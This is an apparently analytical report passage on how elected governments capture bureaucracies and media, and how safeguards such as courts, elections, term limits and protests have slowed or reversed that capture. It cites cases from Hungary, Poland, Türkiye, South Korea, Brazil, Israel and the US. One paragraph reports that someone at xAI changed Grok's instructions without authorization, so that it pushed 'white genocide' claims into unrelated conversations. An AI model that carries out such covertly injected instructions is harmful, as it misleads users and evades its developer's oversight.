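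Appointees may also get the harder programmes to run, which would make them look worse than they are. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) largely avoids this problem by comparing Brazilian towns where a challenger's party narrowly won or narrowly lost the mayor's office. Where a new party took over, town-run schools replaced more staff and pupils' test scores were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower. Schools outside the mayor's control showed no such effect. The loss is small, and a leader might accept it in exchange for control.

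A government can do more damage when it removes specialists it cannot easily replace. In February 2025, the Trump administration dismissed several hundred employees of the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons, then tried to bring most of them back within days. Finding a suitable person for even one post can also be difficult. Trump withdrew his first nominee to run the Bureau of Labor Statistics after about seven weeks because economists, including some conservatives, had questioned the nominee's qualifications.

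Leaders have eased the shortage of recruits in several ways. In Brazil, Jair Bolsonaro brought in military officers, who already had training and experience running organizations. Rafael Correa doubled the number of ministries in Ecuador's cabinet over ten years, which let him add people without first removing others. Trump gave allies temporary "special government employee" status, which exempted them from some conflict-of-interest rules. Türkiye's government hired thousands of contract teachers in the autumn of 2016, selecting them partly by interview. AI that could do officials' work would further reduce the need for recruits.

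Fear can also reduce the number of replacements a leader needs, because officials who could lose their jobs at any time may comply. If each dismissal persuaded nine others to go along, a leader could control 8,000 posts with 800 replacements, and the experienced staff who stayed would keep the agencies working. This may be the most important effect of removing job protection, but it is hard to measure because, unlike a dismissal, an official's decision not to write a critical memo usually leaves no record.

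## How quickly have the media been captured?

Elected governments have taken over public broadcasters and media regulators within months of coming to power, but gaining control of most large private outlets has taken them eight years or more. Public broadcasters are quicker to capture because they have only a few top managers, and the state usually has a say in choosing them. Private media have many owners, and a government has to win over, wear down or buy out each of them.

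| Country | Starting point | Step | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 16 November 2015: government takes office | New head of public television | 53 days |
| Hungary | 29 May 2010: government takes office | Governing party's nominees fill the Media Council | Under 5 months |
| United States | 20 January 2025: Trump returns to office | Congress withdraws public broadcasting funds | 6 months |
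| Slovakia | 25 October 2023: government takes office | New public broadcaster replaces the old one | 8 months |
| Hungary | 29 May 2010: government takes office | Allies merge their outlets into one foundation | 8½ years |
| Türkiye | November 2002: government takes office | Biggest independent media group goes to a friendly owner | Over 15 years |

### Public broadcasters and regulators

At the end of December 2015, Poland's PiS majority passed a law that ended the terms of public television and radio managers and let the treasury minister choose their successors. It took effect on 8 January 2016, and Jacek Kurski, a former PiS politician, became head of the public television company TVP the same day. As Carrier and Carothers note, the government used its control to purge critical journalists. More than 200 lost their jobs or resigned.

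In December 2016 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the law had wrongly bypassed the broadcasting council that the constitution provides for. By then PiS had moved the power of appointment to a new National Media Council, where it held a majority, so the ruling changed little. International observers found that TVP had served as a campaign tool for President Duda in the 2020 election.

Slovakia's government abolished the public broadcaster in 2024. A new one replaced it on 1 July, which ended the director's term early.

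Hungary's government began by taking control of the media regulator. Laws passed in 2010 created a Media Council with power over licences, mergers and fines, and by October nominees of Orbán's party, Fidesz, held all five seats. Their nine-year terms were long enough to span two parliamentary elections. The laws drew international criticism mainly for their fines and their vague rules on content. The Constitutional Court struck down some of the rules for newspapers and websites in December 2011, but the council kept its members and its power over broadcasting.

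The council also gave the government a hold on public media. According to media-ownership.eu, the council appointed the head of MTVA, a body set up in 2011 that came to include eight television channels, eight radio channels and the national news agency. The agency gave its reports to other outlets for free, so a small radio station that could not afford reporters could end up broadcasting the government's version of events without anyone pressuring it.

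A new government can use appointments to undo a capture just as quickly. After Orbán lost the April 2026 election, the new parliament passed a media law on 23 June, and the terms of the public media's managers ended four days later, according to ta3's *Radikálna reforma v Maďarsku prešla* (2026). But Pester Lloyd's *Ungarns Staatsmedien* (2026) points out that the reorganization centralizes control, although it also writes independence into law. A later government might therefore be able to take over the broadcaster as easily as Orbán did.

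### Why private outlets take longer

Most of the ways a government can put pressure on a private outlet are slow. A regulator can refuse to renew a broadcasting licence, but only when it expires, and newspapers and websites usually don't need one. The Hungarian station Klubrádió, which often criticized the government, stayed on the air until February 2021, more than ten years after Fidesz nominees took over the Media Council. Lawsuits and tax inspections can start at any time, but a rich owner can fight them for years.

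Advertising by ministries and state companies is less visible. Suppose a newspaper costs €10 million a year to run. It earns €8 million from readers and private advertisers and €3 million from state advertising, leaving a profit of €1 million. If the government withdraws its advertising, the paper loses €2 million a year. A friend of the government who expects €5 million in state advertising could make a profit of €3 million a year from the same paper. The owner now has a reason to sell to the friend, although the government hasn't banned anything. How soon the paper is sold depends on how long the owner can bear the losses.

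*State advertising as an instrument of transformation of the media market* compares three Hungarian governments between 2006 and 2017 and concludes that state advertising served to reward allies, distort the market and build an uncritical media empire. The practice continued. MJRC's *New Report Reveals Political Influence Skewing Financial Outcomes in Hungarian Media* (2025) describes a study of 20 media companies, which found that those close to Fidesz received a disproportionate share of state advertising, often regardless of their audience.

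Allies of the Hungarian government bought outlets one at a time. A government film commissioner acquired TV2, one of the two largest commercial channels, in 2015. The leading opposition newspaper, *Népszabadság*, closed suddenly in October 2016, and weeks later a company linked to a friend of Orbán's bought its publisher. By the summer of 2017, owners friendly to the government held every regional daily.

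In November 2018 most of these owners donated their outlets to a new foundation, KESMA. Atlatszo's *Propaganda machine* (2019) counted 476 outlets under its control and judged that the merger probably broke Hungarian limits on media concentration. Within about a week of the merger, the government declared it to be of national strategic importance, which exempted it from review by the competition authority. The merger was quick because the owners had already done the slow work of buying the outlets. Purchases continued afterwards. In 2025 a pro-government company bought *Blikk*, the country's most popular newspaper, from its Swiss owner, according to the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford.

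Mérték's *Fidesz friendly media dominate everywhere* (2019) estimated from 2017 company accounts that the government's side, including public media, received nearly 80% of revenue in Hungary's news market. The figure measures revenue, though it is often cited as if it measured audiences. Mérték (2025) found that independent outlets were extremely popular and often shaped public opinion, despite earning a much smaller share of revenue.

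A media empire that depends on state money is also fragile. Within weeks of Hungary's 2026 election, before the new government had passed any media law, prominent pro-Orbán outlets had pushed out senior figures and cut programmes as they faced the loss of state advertising. Reuters (2026) called this a swift unravelling.

**Türkiye.** Erdoğan's government relied more on courts, tax inspectors and state banks. In 2007 a state fund seized the newspaper *Sabah* and the channel ATV from their owner over debts. The only bidder was a company run by Erdoğan's son-in-law, and two state banks lent it $750 million for the purchase. In 2009 the authorities fined Doğan, the country's largest media group, about $2.5 billion for unpaid taxes after its papers reported on corruption allegations against people close to the government. Doğan sold two newspapers in 2011. In 2018 it sold the rest of its media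 outlets, including *Hürriyet* and CNN Türk, to a pro-government conglomerate, which also borrowed from a state bank to buy them. Reporters Without Borders estimates that about 90% of the national media are now under government control.

Closing an outlet is much faster than buying one. In Turkey, an emergency decree shut more than 130 media organizations, including publishing houses, twelve days after the failed coup of July 2016. However, closing an outlet silences a critic without giving the government a newspaper that opposition readers trust.

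Poland's PiS government never fully captured the media. In December 2020, five years after PiS took office, a state-controlled oil company announced that it was buying 20 regional dailies. In 2021 parliament passed a bill that would have forced the American owner of TVN, the main critical broadcaster, to sell its majority stake. The United States objected, and President Duda vetoed the bill. TVN was still independent when PiS lost power. Foreign owners can be easier to buy out when they see a country as a minor market, as several did in Hungary, but a powerful government may also defend them.

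### Pressure without ownership in the United States

V-Dem's score for freedom of expression in the United States fell from 0.94 in 2023 to 0.73 in 2025, its lowest level since the end of the Second World War. Nord and colleagues report that the ratings for critical coverage, government censorship efforts and harassment of journalists fell fastest. Part of the decline came in 2024, before Trump returned to office. Nord and colleagues link that part to his campaign threats against broadcasters and to Jeff Bezos's decision to stop *The Washington Post*, which he owns, from endorsing Kamala Harris. Neither was a government act, so the full drop overstates what Trump did as president. In a commentary in the same publication, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators stand by the data but criticize the report's "inflated language" and its lack of attention to uncertainty.

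The quickest changes were to reporters' access. In February 2025 the White House barred the Associated Press from events because the agency kept using the name "Gulf of Mexico". The White House also began choosing the reporters in the press pool, the small group that follows the president where space is limited. In April a judge ordered the White House to readmit the agency, but an appeals court suspended most of that order in June. In October most major outlets gave up their Pentagon passes rather than accept new limits on publishing information that officials had not authorized. These measures make reporting harder, but they don't let the government decide what a newspaper prints.

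Trump has also personally sued ABC, CBS and the *Des Moines Register* before his second inauguration, and *The Wall Street Journal* and *The New York Times* after it. According to Carrier and Carothers, no sitting president had previously sued a media organization for defamation. ABC's owner settled for $15 million and CBS's owner, Paramount, for $16 million, while the newspapers fought their cases. Paramount was waiting for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to approve its merger with the film company Skydance, and the approval came about three weeks after the settlement. This shows why a company with other business before the government is an easier target than one that only publishes news, though the timing doesn't prove that Paramount settled in exchange for approval. In February 2026 the merged company agreed to buy Warner Bros. Discovery, the owner of CNN, in another deal that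 needed the government's clearance.

The FCC has opened investigations into the public broadcasters NPR and PBS and into Comcast, which owns NBC. In September 2025 its chair, Brendan Carr, threatened action over remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel, and ABC suspended Kimmel's show. The network brought it back within a week, after viewers protested and cancelled subscriptions. In January 2026 FBI agents investigating a leak searched the home of a *Washington Post* reporter.

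In July 2025 Congress withdrew about $1.1 billion from the Corporation for Public Broadcasting. The corporation, which had passed federal money to local stations, began to shut down in August. Supporters of the cut considered public broadcasting biased to the left and argued that taxpayers should not have to pay for it. Small stations lost the most, since they have few other sources of income. But unlike Orbán and PiS, who kept public broadcasting and used it, the government also gave up a means of control, because it can't threaten to withhold money that stations no longer receive.

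Carrier and Carothers judged in August 2025 that the US media were less structurally constrained than those in Hungary, Poland or Türkiye, because Trump had not gone as far in restricting outlets by law or taking them over. The steep decline in V-Dem's ratings is compatible with this, since its experts rate how freely journalists work in practice. None of the later episodes above required a new law restricting the press. However, the sale of CNN's parent company shows that ownership can also change quickly when a few large companies hold many outlets.

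### How common is censorship?

Nord and colleagues found that government efforts to censor the media had worsened in 32 of the 44 countries that were autocratizing in 2025, more than for any other indicator. Media self-censorship had worsened in 26 and harassment of journalists in 23. An indicator counted as worse if its rating had fallen by at least half a point on V-Dem's scale since the country's decline began, and by more than the margin of uncertainty.

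A country where censorship has worsened is more likely to be on the list, because the index V-Dem uses to identify declines covers freedom of expression but not the courts. The figure therefore doesn't establish that incumbents attack the media more often than the courts. It also covers more than elected leaders dismantling a democracy, since 16 of the 44 were already autocracies when their decline began.

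### Do traditional outlets still matter?

Fewer people now get their news from television or news organizations' own sites. Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) found that, on average across 48 markets, 54% of people use social media and video networks for news, compared with 52% for television and 51% for news organizations' websites and apps. This was the first year that social media and video networks led. Since 2020, the share of people using television for news has fallen by 13 percentage points, and the share using news sites has fallen by 12. Among people aged 18 to 24, 52% name social media, video networks or AI chatbots as their main source of news.

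Chatbots are still a small source of news. The share of people who use them for news each week rose from 7% to 10% in a year but did not grow in the United States, Britain, France or Germany.

Control of traditional outlets is still valuable. Television remains the main news source for people aged 45 and over. Much of the news on platforms comes from established outlets, and only 12% of people rely on social media and video networks alone. Chatbots can summarize reporting, but someone still has to do it. Only 4% of people who use chatbots for news regularly click through to the original sources, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, so most would not notice if an answer drew on a captured outlet.

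Hungary suggests that there are limits to what a government gains by capturing the media. With its media foundation in place, Fidesz won the 2022 election but lost the one in 2026. Independent journalists had turned to donations and moved to websites and YouTube, platforms the government could not buy. Voters had other reasons to turn against Orbán, including a weak economy, so the result doesn't show how much the independent outlets contributed.

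An American president has more influence over the platforms, because most of the large ones are American companies. In 2025 Meta, X and YouTube paid roughly $60 million in total to settle lawsuits Trump brought over the suspension of his accounts. In January 2026 a group of investors that included Oracle, whose co-founder Larry Ellison is a Trump ally, took over TikTok's US business under a law that required its Chinese owner to sell. That deal affected more people than all of KESMA's newspapers reach, though a change of owner does not prove that what users see has changed.

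Governments can block media they cannot buy, including chatbots. In July 2025 a Turkish court restricted access to some answers from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, soon after it produced insults about President Erdoğan. Whoever controls a chatbot can change its answers even faster. In May 2025 someone at xAI changed Grok's instructions without authorization, and it began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Users noticed within hours, and the company reversed the change. A subtler change, such as an instruction to leave out one kind of story, would be much harder to spot.

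## Which safeguards have slowed or stopped capture?

Elections, term limits and impeachment have removed incumbents who were weakening the checks on their power. Courts, coalition partners and foreign pressure have mostly delayed such incumbents, which helped when they later had to face a reasonably fair election. The safeguards took anywhere from hours to more than a decade to work.

| Safeguard | Case | Time taken | Result |
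|---|---|---|---|
| Vote in parliament | South Korea, 2024 | 6 hours | President lifted martial law |
| Protests and a general strike | Israel, 2023 | 82 days | Government paused its plan |
| Impeachment | South Korea, 2025 | 122 days | President lost office |
| Election | Brazil, 2022 | 4 years | President lost office |
| Term limit | Colombia, 2010 | 8 years | President left office |
| Election | Poland, 2023 | 8 years | Government lost office |
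| Freeze on EU funds | Hungary, 2022 | 12½ years | Government lost money but stayed in power |

The South Korean times run from the declaration of martial law, the Israeli time from the announcement of the plan, and the others from the incumbent's first day in office.

### How often have democracies stopped a decline?

According to *How democracies prevail*, a democracy that was not already declining had about a 2% chance of starting to decline in any given year between 1900 and 2019. Over 30 years, an average democracy had roughly an even chance of at least one decline. Of the 84 declines that had ended by 2019, only 19 (23%) stopped while the country was still a democracy.

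A later version of the same data shows a lower survival rate. *Democracy in Trouble*, by Williamson, Akor and Edgell, counts ten declines up to 2022 that democracies survived and 65 that they did not, a survival rate of 13%. V-Dem recalculates old scores every year, which probably explains part of the difference, since a small revision can remove a mild decline from the data.

Weyland (2024) is much more optimistic in *Why Democracy Survives Populism*, finding that only seven of 40 populist governments in Latin America and Europe between 1985 and 2020 led to authoritarian rule. Weyland counts every populist who took office, including those who failed early, while V-Dem's data leave out early failures and include coups.

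Researchers also disagree about how to classify individual countries. Weyland lists Rafael Correa of Ecuador among the leaders who destroyed democracy, while Williamson and colleagues treat Ecuador as a democracy that survived. Because the data include only ten surviving democracies, even one such disagreement can affect the findings.

### Do strong courts protect democracy?

Countries whose courts constrained the executive more were less likely to begin a decline in democracy and more likely to stop one, according to the statistical models in *How democracies prevail*. Constraints by the legislature made no significant difference to either. Wealthier countries were less likely to begin a decline, but wealth was not associated with stopping one. Countries with longer experience of democracy were less likely to begin a decline and more likely to stop one.

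The estimated difference for courts is large. A declining democracy with an 85% chance of avoiding breakdown each year has a 44% chance of lasting five years. By the study's estimate, an otherwise identical country scoring 0.2 higher on judicial constraints would have a 92% chance each year and a 66% chance over five years. This five-year estimate is very uncertain and could be anywhere from about 51% to 79%.

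These figures show that democracies with strong courts tend to survive, but they don't establish that a stronger court would save a fragile democracy. The model uses the strength of the courts one year earlier, and by then an incumbent may already have weakened them, so a weak court may only be a sign that capture is well advanced. Strong courts are also more common in countries with established parties and a free press. The study controls for some of these advantages but makes no firm causal claims.

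Williamson and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by comparing countries that started from similar positions. They looked at incumbent-driven declines that lasted at least three years and paired each democracy that survived with one that broke down. They matched the pairs on the year the decline began and the Electoral Democracy Index (EDI) at the time.

| Survived | Starting EDI | Broke down | Starting EDI |
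|---|---|---|---|
| India, 1971–1975 | 0.66 | Sri Lanka, 1970–1983 | 0.66 |
| Bulgaria, 2001–2018 | 0.72 | India, 2000–2017 | 0.74 |
| Ecuador, 2007–2013 | 0.70 | Türkiye, 2005–2013 | 0.68 |
| South Korea, 2008–2014 | 0.85 | Hungary, 2006–2018 | 0.85 |
| Slovenia, 2011–2021 | 0.87 | Hungary, 2006–2018 | 0.85 |

Most pairs also had similar starting ratings on 23 detailed indicators, such as media censorship and voter intimidation, so differences in these ratings can't explain much of the difference in outcomes. But the EDI leaves out courts and legislatures, which may have been much stronger in one country of a pair than in the other. South Korea was also far richer than Hungary.

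In the surviving countries, corruption scandals tended to set off protests that led to reforms and a new government. Moldova followed the same course, although Williamson and colleagues left it out of their main comparison because oligarchs, not an elected leader, had captured the state. In 2015 Moldovans learned that insiders had taken more than $1 billion from three banks, about an eighth of the country's annual output. The protests that followed helped bring down the government. This safeguard is hard to plan for because it depends on the incumbent's side stealing so much that the public finds out.

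### Elections the incumbent can lose

*When Do Autocratizing Incumbents Lose Elections?*, by Hern and Jacob, covers 105 elections between 1995 and 2024 in which an incumbent leader or party sought re-election while democracy was declining. The incumbent lost 30 of them (29%). Incumbents lost 22 of 54 elections (41%) in countries that were still democracies, but only 8 of 51 (16%) in autocracies.

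An incumbent who faced a 41% risk of defeat in each election would have about a 21% chance of winning three in a row. If the country became an autocracy after the first win and the risk fell to 16% for the next two elections, the chance of winning all three would double to about 42%. This calculation applies average risks to every incumbent, but it shows why the first election after capture begins is such a valuable opportunity to stop it.

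Hern and Jacob distinguish the visibility of an attack on democracy from its scope. Jailing an opposition leader, for example, is much more visible than changing the rules on media ownership. They measure scope by counting how many of six areas are deteriorating at once: free expression, free association, clean elections, civil liberties, the courts and the legislature.

Incumbents who used more visible methods lost more often. In democracies, a one-standard-deviation increase in visibility was associated with a 15-percentage-point higher chance of defeat. The breadth of the attack made almost no difference across all the elections, though in autocracies broader attacks were associated with fewer defeats. An incumbent who quietly weakens five checks on their power may therefore be less likely to lose an election than one who openly attacks a single newspaper.

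Using opinion polls, Hern and Jacob found that popular leaders were more likely to turn to visible repression. This is evidence against another possible explanation for the pattern, that incumbents use visible repression because they are already losing. The evidence that quiet methods differ from visible ones is weaker. In democracies, quiet methods were associated with a 10-point higher chance of defeat, which is not statistically significant but is close to the 15 points for visible methods.

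Stronger remaining checks also went with defeat, by 11 points across all 105 elections. Within democracies the figure was only 4 points and not significant, and within autocracies it was 8. The overall figure is higher than both because democracies have stronger checks and also vote incumbents out more often. So some of it reflects the general difference between democracies and autocracies, not an effect of the checks. (The project's website also says at one point that the erosion of checks predicts defeat, which contradicts its own detailed results.)

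Elections fail as a safeguard when nobody can enforce the result. In Venezuela in July 2024, the electoral authority declared Nicolás Maduro the winner without publishing detailed results. The opposition had collected copies of most tally sheets, which showed its candidate winning about two-thirds of the vote. Maduro still stayed in power until US forces seized him in January 2026.

### Term limits

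A term limit removes a leader even when voters would have kept them. It also gives people in the leader's own party who want the job a reason to enforce it. Opposition inside his party helped stop Carlos Menem of Argentina from running for a third consecutive term in 1999. In Colombia, the Constitutional Court blocked a referendum in 2010 that would have let the popular president Álvaro Uribe run again, and he complied.

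*Populism's Threat to Democracy* (Weyland 2020) also describes how leaders have evaded term limits. Hugo Chávez lost a referendum on abolishing term limits in Venezuela in 2007, then won another in 2009. Evo Morales lost a referendum on term limits in Bolivia in 2016, but judges friendly to his government let him run anyway. Enforcing a term limit therefore usually depends on a court or party that the leader does not control, and a leader who has been in office for eight years has had time to capture both.

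A leader can also get around term limits by changing jobs. Williamson and colleagues point out that nothing in Serbia's constitution would stop Aleksandar Vučić from returning as prime minister after his last term as president.

### Constitutions, courts and coalitions

A constitution that is hard to amend forces an incumbent to win over opponents or wait for a bigger election victory. In August 2021, Brazil's president, Jair Bolsonaro, wanted a constitutional amendment to add printed records to the country's electronic voting, which he claimed was open to fraud. The lower house voted 229 to 218 in favor, but the amendment needed 308 votes and failed. A simple-majority rule would have let him change the voting system a year before an election he was likely to lose.

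Weyland argues that populists have destroyed democracy only where institutions were weak and a crisis or windfall made the leader overwhelmingly popular. In Peru, Alberto Fujimori faced both hyperinflation and a guerrilla war, and more than 80% of the public supported him when he closed Congress in 1992. Carlos Menem tamed hyperinflation in Argentina and Álvaro Uribe weakened a guerrilla movement in Colombia, but neither gained enough support to override his country's stronger institutions. Weyland identified these conditions from the same cases he uses them to explain, so a new set of countries would be a better test.

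In 2020 Weyland considered a collapse of American democracy "very unlikely", largely because the US constitution is so rigid. The United States still counts as a democracy, which is consistent with that view. But while a rigid constitution makes it hard to take powers away from Congress, it can't make Congress use them, and V-Dem's rating of legislative constraints still fell by almost a third in 2025.

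Staggered terms for judges work in a similar way, by making an incumbent wait several years for enough vacancies. They don't protect against a government that dismisses judges. El Salvador's constitutional judges served nine-year terms that ended at different times, but the legislature still replaced all five in one evening. In Poland, the timing of vacancies helped the Constitutional Tribunal resist capture for 13 months.

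Coalition partners can refuse to vote for changes that would make them unnecessary. In Italy, Silvio Berlusconi's party never won a majority on its own. When he tried to strengthen the prime minister's powers, his allies insisted on so many other amendments that the package became incoherent, and voters rejected it in 2006. In Slovakia, unreliable partners held back Vladimír Mečiar until he lost the 1998 election.

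Most of the evidence on coalitions comes from such cases, and Slovakia also provides a counterexample. Weyland cites the fall of Prime Minister Robert Fico in 2018, after mass protests, as a success for democracy. But Fico returned in 2023, again leading a coalition, and this time his partners helped him replace the public broadcaster.

### Federal states and foreign funders

In a federal system, opponents of the national government can run states, control police forces and build a record to campaign on. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Brazil's Supreme Court confirmed that governors could impose restrictions that Bolsonaro opposed. But across the 105 elections, Hern and Jacob found no significant link between how strong regional and local governments were and whether the incumbent lost. National governments can also take powers back from local ones. After an opposition politician won the mayoralty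 of Caracas in 2008, Chávez's allies created a new authority above the mayor and gave it most of the city's budget.

Foreign governments and international organizations can make capture expensive. In December 2022 the EU suspended €6.3 billion in payments to Hungary over corruption and weak controls on public spending. It was also withholding other funds until Hungary strengthened its courts. A year later, the European Commission released about €10 billion, saying Hungary had made the required court reforms. The release came the day before a summit where the Commission needed Viktor Orbán not to veto membership talks with Ukraine. Orbán could bargain with his vote on other European matters, and he stayed in office until Hungarian voters removed him in 2026.

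Neighbours have acted faster in smaller countries. In June 2014 Lesotho's prime minister, Thomas Thabane, suspended parliament to avoid a vote of no confidence. After soldiers seized government buildings in August, he fled to South Africa. According to Williamson and colleagues, the regional bloc, the Southern African Development Community, arranged for him to return within days, for parliament to reopen in October and for an election to be held the following February. But soldiers kept attacking opponents and journalists, and the decline lasted until 2017.

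### Protest and opposition strategy

Protest makes it harder for legislators, judges and police officers to support the incumbent. Hern and Jacob found no link between the general level of mobilization and election defeats, but they used a yearly rating, which could easily miss a protest that mattered for one week.

*What halts democratic erosion?* (Laebens and Lührmann, 2021) examines three declines that stopped before democracy broke down: Benin (2007–2012), Ecuador (2008–2010) and South Korea (2008–2016). In each case, term limits or independent courts constrained the leader while an economic downturn or corruption scandal turned the public against them. In South Korea, President Park Geun-hye's approval rating fell to 5% by November 2016. Huge protests followed, parliament impeached her in December, and the Constitutional Court removed her in March 2017.

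Laebens and Lührmann chose only declines that stopped, so their study can't show how often the same combination fails. Success also didn't always last. Benin stopped qualifying as a democracy under its next president, Patrice Talon.

Opposition parties can also weaken their own position by boycotting elections. In 2005 Venezuela's main opposition parties boycotted the parliamentary election because they distrusted the electoral authority. Chávez's supporters won every seat, and for the next five years he faced almost no resistance in the legislature. A boycott denies the incumbent some legitimacy, but it also gives up seats the opposition could have used to slow capture.

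### Refusal by soldiers and police

A leader who closes a parliament by force needs people to enforce the closure. Fujimori had the army's support in 1992 and succeeded. Guatemala's president, Jorge Serrano, tried to copy him a year later, but the Constitutional Court ruled against him, the army withdrew its support, and he fled the country within about a week.

Soldiers are an unreliable safeguard, because an army strong enough to stop a president can also overthrow one. In 2009 Honduran soldiers seized President Manuel Zelaya, who was pursuing a new constitution despite court rulings, and flew him out of the country. Most governments called it a coup, though some accounts treat it as a check on a populist. Democracy is safer when soldiers refuse an unlawful order but take no further action.

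### South Korea's six hours of martial law

In April 2024 the opposition won 192 of the 300 seats in South Korea's National Assembly, leaving President Yoon Suk Yeol unable to pass laws without it. According to prosecutors, Yoon discussed martial law with military and security officials about ten times from March onwards. His defence minister objected, and in September Yoon replaced him with Kim Yong-hyun, who supported the idea. According to the charges described in Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026), Yoon had drones flown over Pyongyang around October to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law.

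| Time, 3–4 December 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27 | Yoon declares martial law on television |
| About 23:00 | A military decree bans political activity and puts the media under military control |
| Shortly before midnight | Special forces land by helicopter at the National Assembly |
| About 00:30 | Soldiers break windows to enter the main building |
| 01:02 | All 190 members present vote to end martial law |
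| 04:30 | The cabinet lifts it |

South Korea's constitution requires the president to end martial law if a majority of all National Assembly members, at least 151, demand it. When martial law was declared in December 2024, the outcome therefore depended on whether enough members could reach the chamber before soldiers stopped the vote. Some climbed over fences while crowds blocked military vehicles and parliamentary staff piled furniture against the doors.

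Reluctance inside the army also helped. Officers who controlled the airspace over Seoul did not know what the helicopters were for and repeatedly refused them clearance, delaying them by about 40 minutes. The soldiers entered the building only about half an hour before the vote, so without that delay they might have arrived before the members had a majority. The soldiers did not drag the members out, although the special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to do so. Yoon denied giving that order.

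Removing Yoon took longer, because impeachment needed 200 votes and the opposition had 192. On 7 December most members of Yoon's party walked out, so only 195 members took part. A week later, after more protests, the motion passed with 204 votes, at least 12 of them from his own party. Yoon lost his powers that day.

The case then went to the Constitutional Court, where three of the nine seats were vacant. Removing Yoon required six votes, so at first a single dissent would have kept him in office. The acting president, Han Duck-soo, refused to appoint the judges parliament had chosen. Parliament impeached him too, and his replacement filled two of the seats. On 3 January 2025, Yoon's guards blocked investigators who came to arrest him, but most stood aside when the investigators returned on 15 January.

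South Korea's President Yoon argued that judges could not review his declaration of martial law because it was an act of government. The Constitutional Court rejected this argument (Asia Business Daily, *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*). After eleven hearings, it unanimously removed him from office on 4 April 2025 (I-CONnect, *South Korean Constitutional Court upholds impeachment of President Yoon*). His opponent Lee Jae Myung won the presidential election in June.

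Criminal trials have taken much longer. In February 2026 a court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for insurrection, and he appealed. In July the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence, partly for using his guards to resist arrest (Kim, 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). On 4 December 2026, two years after martial law ended, an appeals court sentenced him to 23 years in prison over the drone flights.

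South Korea had been much slower to stop an earlier, quieter attack. During a decline that began in 2008 and lasted at least six years, the intelligence agency secretly tried to influence the 2012 election and officials kept a blacklist of artists. When Yoon declared martial law in 2024, live television showed soldiers at the parliament, which gave everyone the same reason to act on the same night. The opposition's majority was just as important, because if Yoon's party had controlled the Assembly, ending martial law would have required dozens of its members to vote against their own president.

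### Brazil after the 2022 election

Bolsonaro lost the presidential election of October 2022 by less than two percentage points. The electoral court announced the result the same evening, and some of his most important allies quickly accepted it, which made it harder to keep the outcome in doubt.

Bolsonaro and the heads of the armed forces then discussed a draft decree to overturn the election result. The army and air force commanders later testified they had refused to take part, while prosecutors said the navy commander had offered his troops. On 8 January 2023, a week after Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva took office, thousands of Bolsonaro's supporters stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace. The military did not join them, and police regained control within hours.

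The election removed Bolsonaro, and the result stood because the commanders refused to support a coup. The electoral court then barred him from office until 2030, and in September 2025 a Supreme Court panel sentenced him to more than 27 years in prison for plotting the coup.

Critics object that Alexandre de Moraes, the justice who led the case, was a target of the alleged plot. They also say the court has taken on too much power by opening its own investigations and ordering social media accounts blocked. The court's defenders reply that prosecutors loyal to Bolsonaro would not have acted. A court that stops an incumbent in this way may be harder to restrain afterwards.

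### Israel's judicial plan

Israel has few of the formal safeguards described above. It has a single legislative chamber, no federal states and no complete written constitution. Its Basic Laws serve as a constitution, but a simple majority can change most of them. On 4 January 2023, six days after Benjamin Netanyahu's government took office with 64 of 120 seats, the justice minister announced a plan to give the coalition control over choosing judges and let parliament override the Supreme Court.

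Supporters argued that the court had given itself the power to strike down laws and that sitting judges could veto new appointments. Opponents answered that the court was almost the only check on a governing majority in Israel.

Hundreds of thousands of people joined weekly protests, and military reservists, including pilots, threatened to stop volunteering for duty. When the defence minister called for a pause in late March, Netanyahu announced his dismissal. Crowds protested that night, and the main trade union federation called a general strike the next day. Netanyahu suspended the plan that evening and later kept the minister in his post.

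The protests delayed the plan but did not remove anyone from power. In July 2023 the coalition passed one part of it, which stopped judges from striking down government decisions as unreasonable. The Supreme Court annulled that law in January 2024 by eight votes to seven. By then the coalition had set aside the rest of the plan because of the war in Gaza. In March 2025 parliament passed a law giving politicians more influence over judicial appointments, to take effect after the next election. This milder version met much less resistance, and the war had made protest harder to sustain.

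### The 2026 US midterms

The elections of 3 November 2026 gave American voters their first nationwide chance to change Congress since Trump returned to office. State and local officials run US elections, which limits a president's power over how they are held. In March 2025, for example, Trump ordered changes to voter registration, including a proof-of-citizenship requirement, but federal judges blocked the main ones.

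State control of elections protects them from the president, but states can still redraw districts to favor one party. In 2025 Texas Republicans redrew their congressional districts at Trump's urging to gain up to five seats, and California's voters approved a new map designed to give Democrats about as many. Votes are still counted honestly under such maps, but there are fewer seats that either party can realistically lose.

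The vote went ahead on schedule. Its winners included the first Black woman elected governor of a state and the first Muslim elected to the Senate, according to the Harvard Ash Center.

A midterm election can restore a check on the president by giving the opposing party control of either chamber of Congress, which lets it block bills, refuse funding and order officials to testify. The election can't remove the president, because that takes a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Only about a third of Senate seats are up for election at a time, so opponents almost always need votes from the president's own party. The Congress elected in the 2026 midterms does not meet until 3 January 2027, 713 days after Trump's second term began.

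## How quickly have captured institutions been restored?

On average, democracy scores have taken about twice as long to recover as they took to fall. Recovery times for individual institutions vary much more. Hungary's new government replaced a loyalist president within about three months of taking office in 2026, while Poland's had not regained the Constitutional Tribunal after two years.

Any estimate of a country's vulnerability should include recovery time, because the harm from losing a check on power depends on how long the loss lasts. Suppose one country has a 20% chance of losing its constitutional court for two years, and another has a 5% chance of losing its court for 20 years. The first country is four times as likely to lose its court, but its expected loss is 0.4 years of protection, compared with one year for the second. Even a two-year loss, however, could cover most of a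 three-year AI transition.

### How many declines turn around?

V-Dem's researchers call a decline in democracy a U-turn if it stops and democratization begins within five years. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) found that 98 of the 204 declines that began and ended between 1900 and 2022 were U-turns, or 48%. The version published in 2025 extends the data to 2023 and raises the share to 52%. Nord gives the counts in a later presentation as 102 of 198 episodes.

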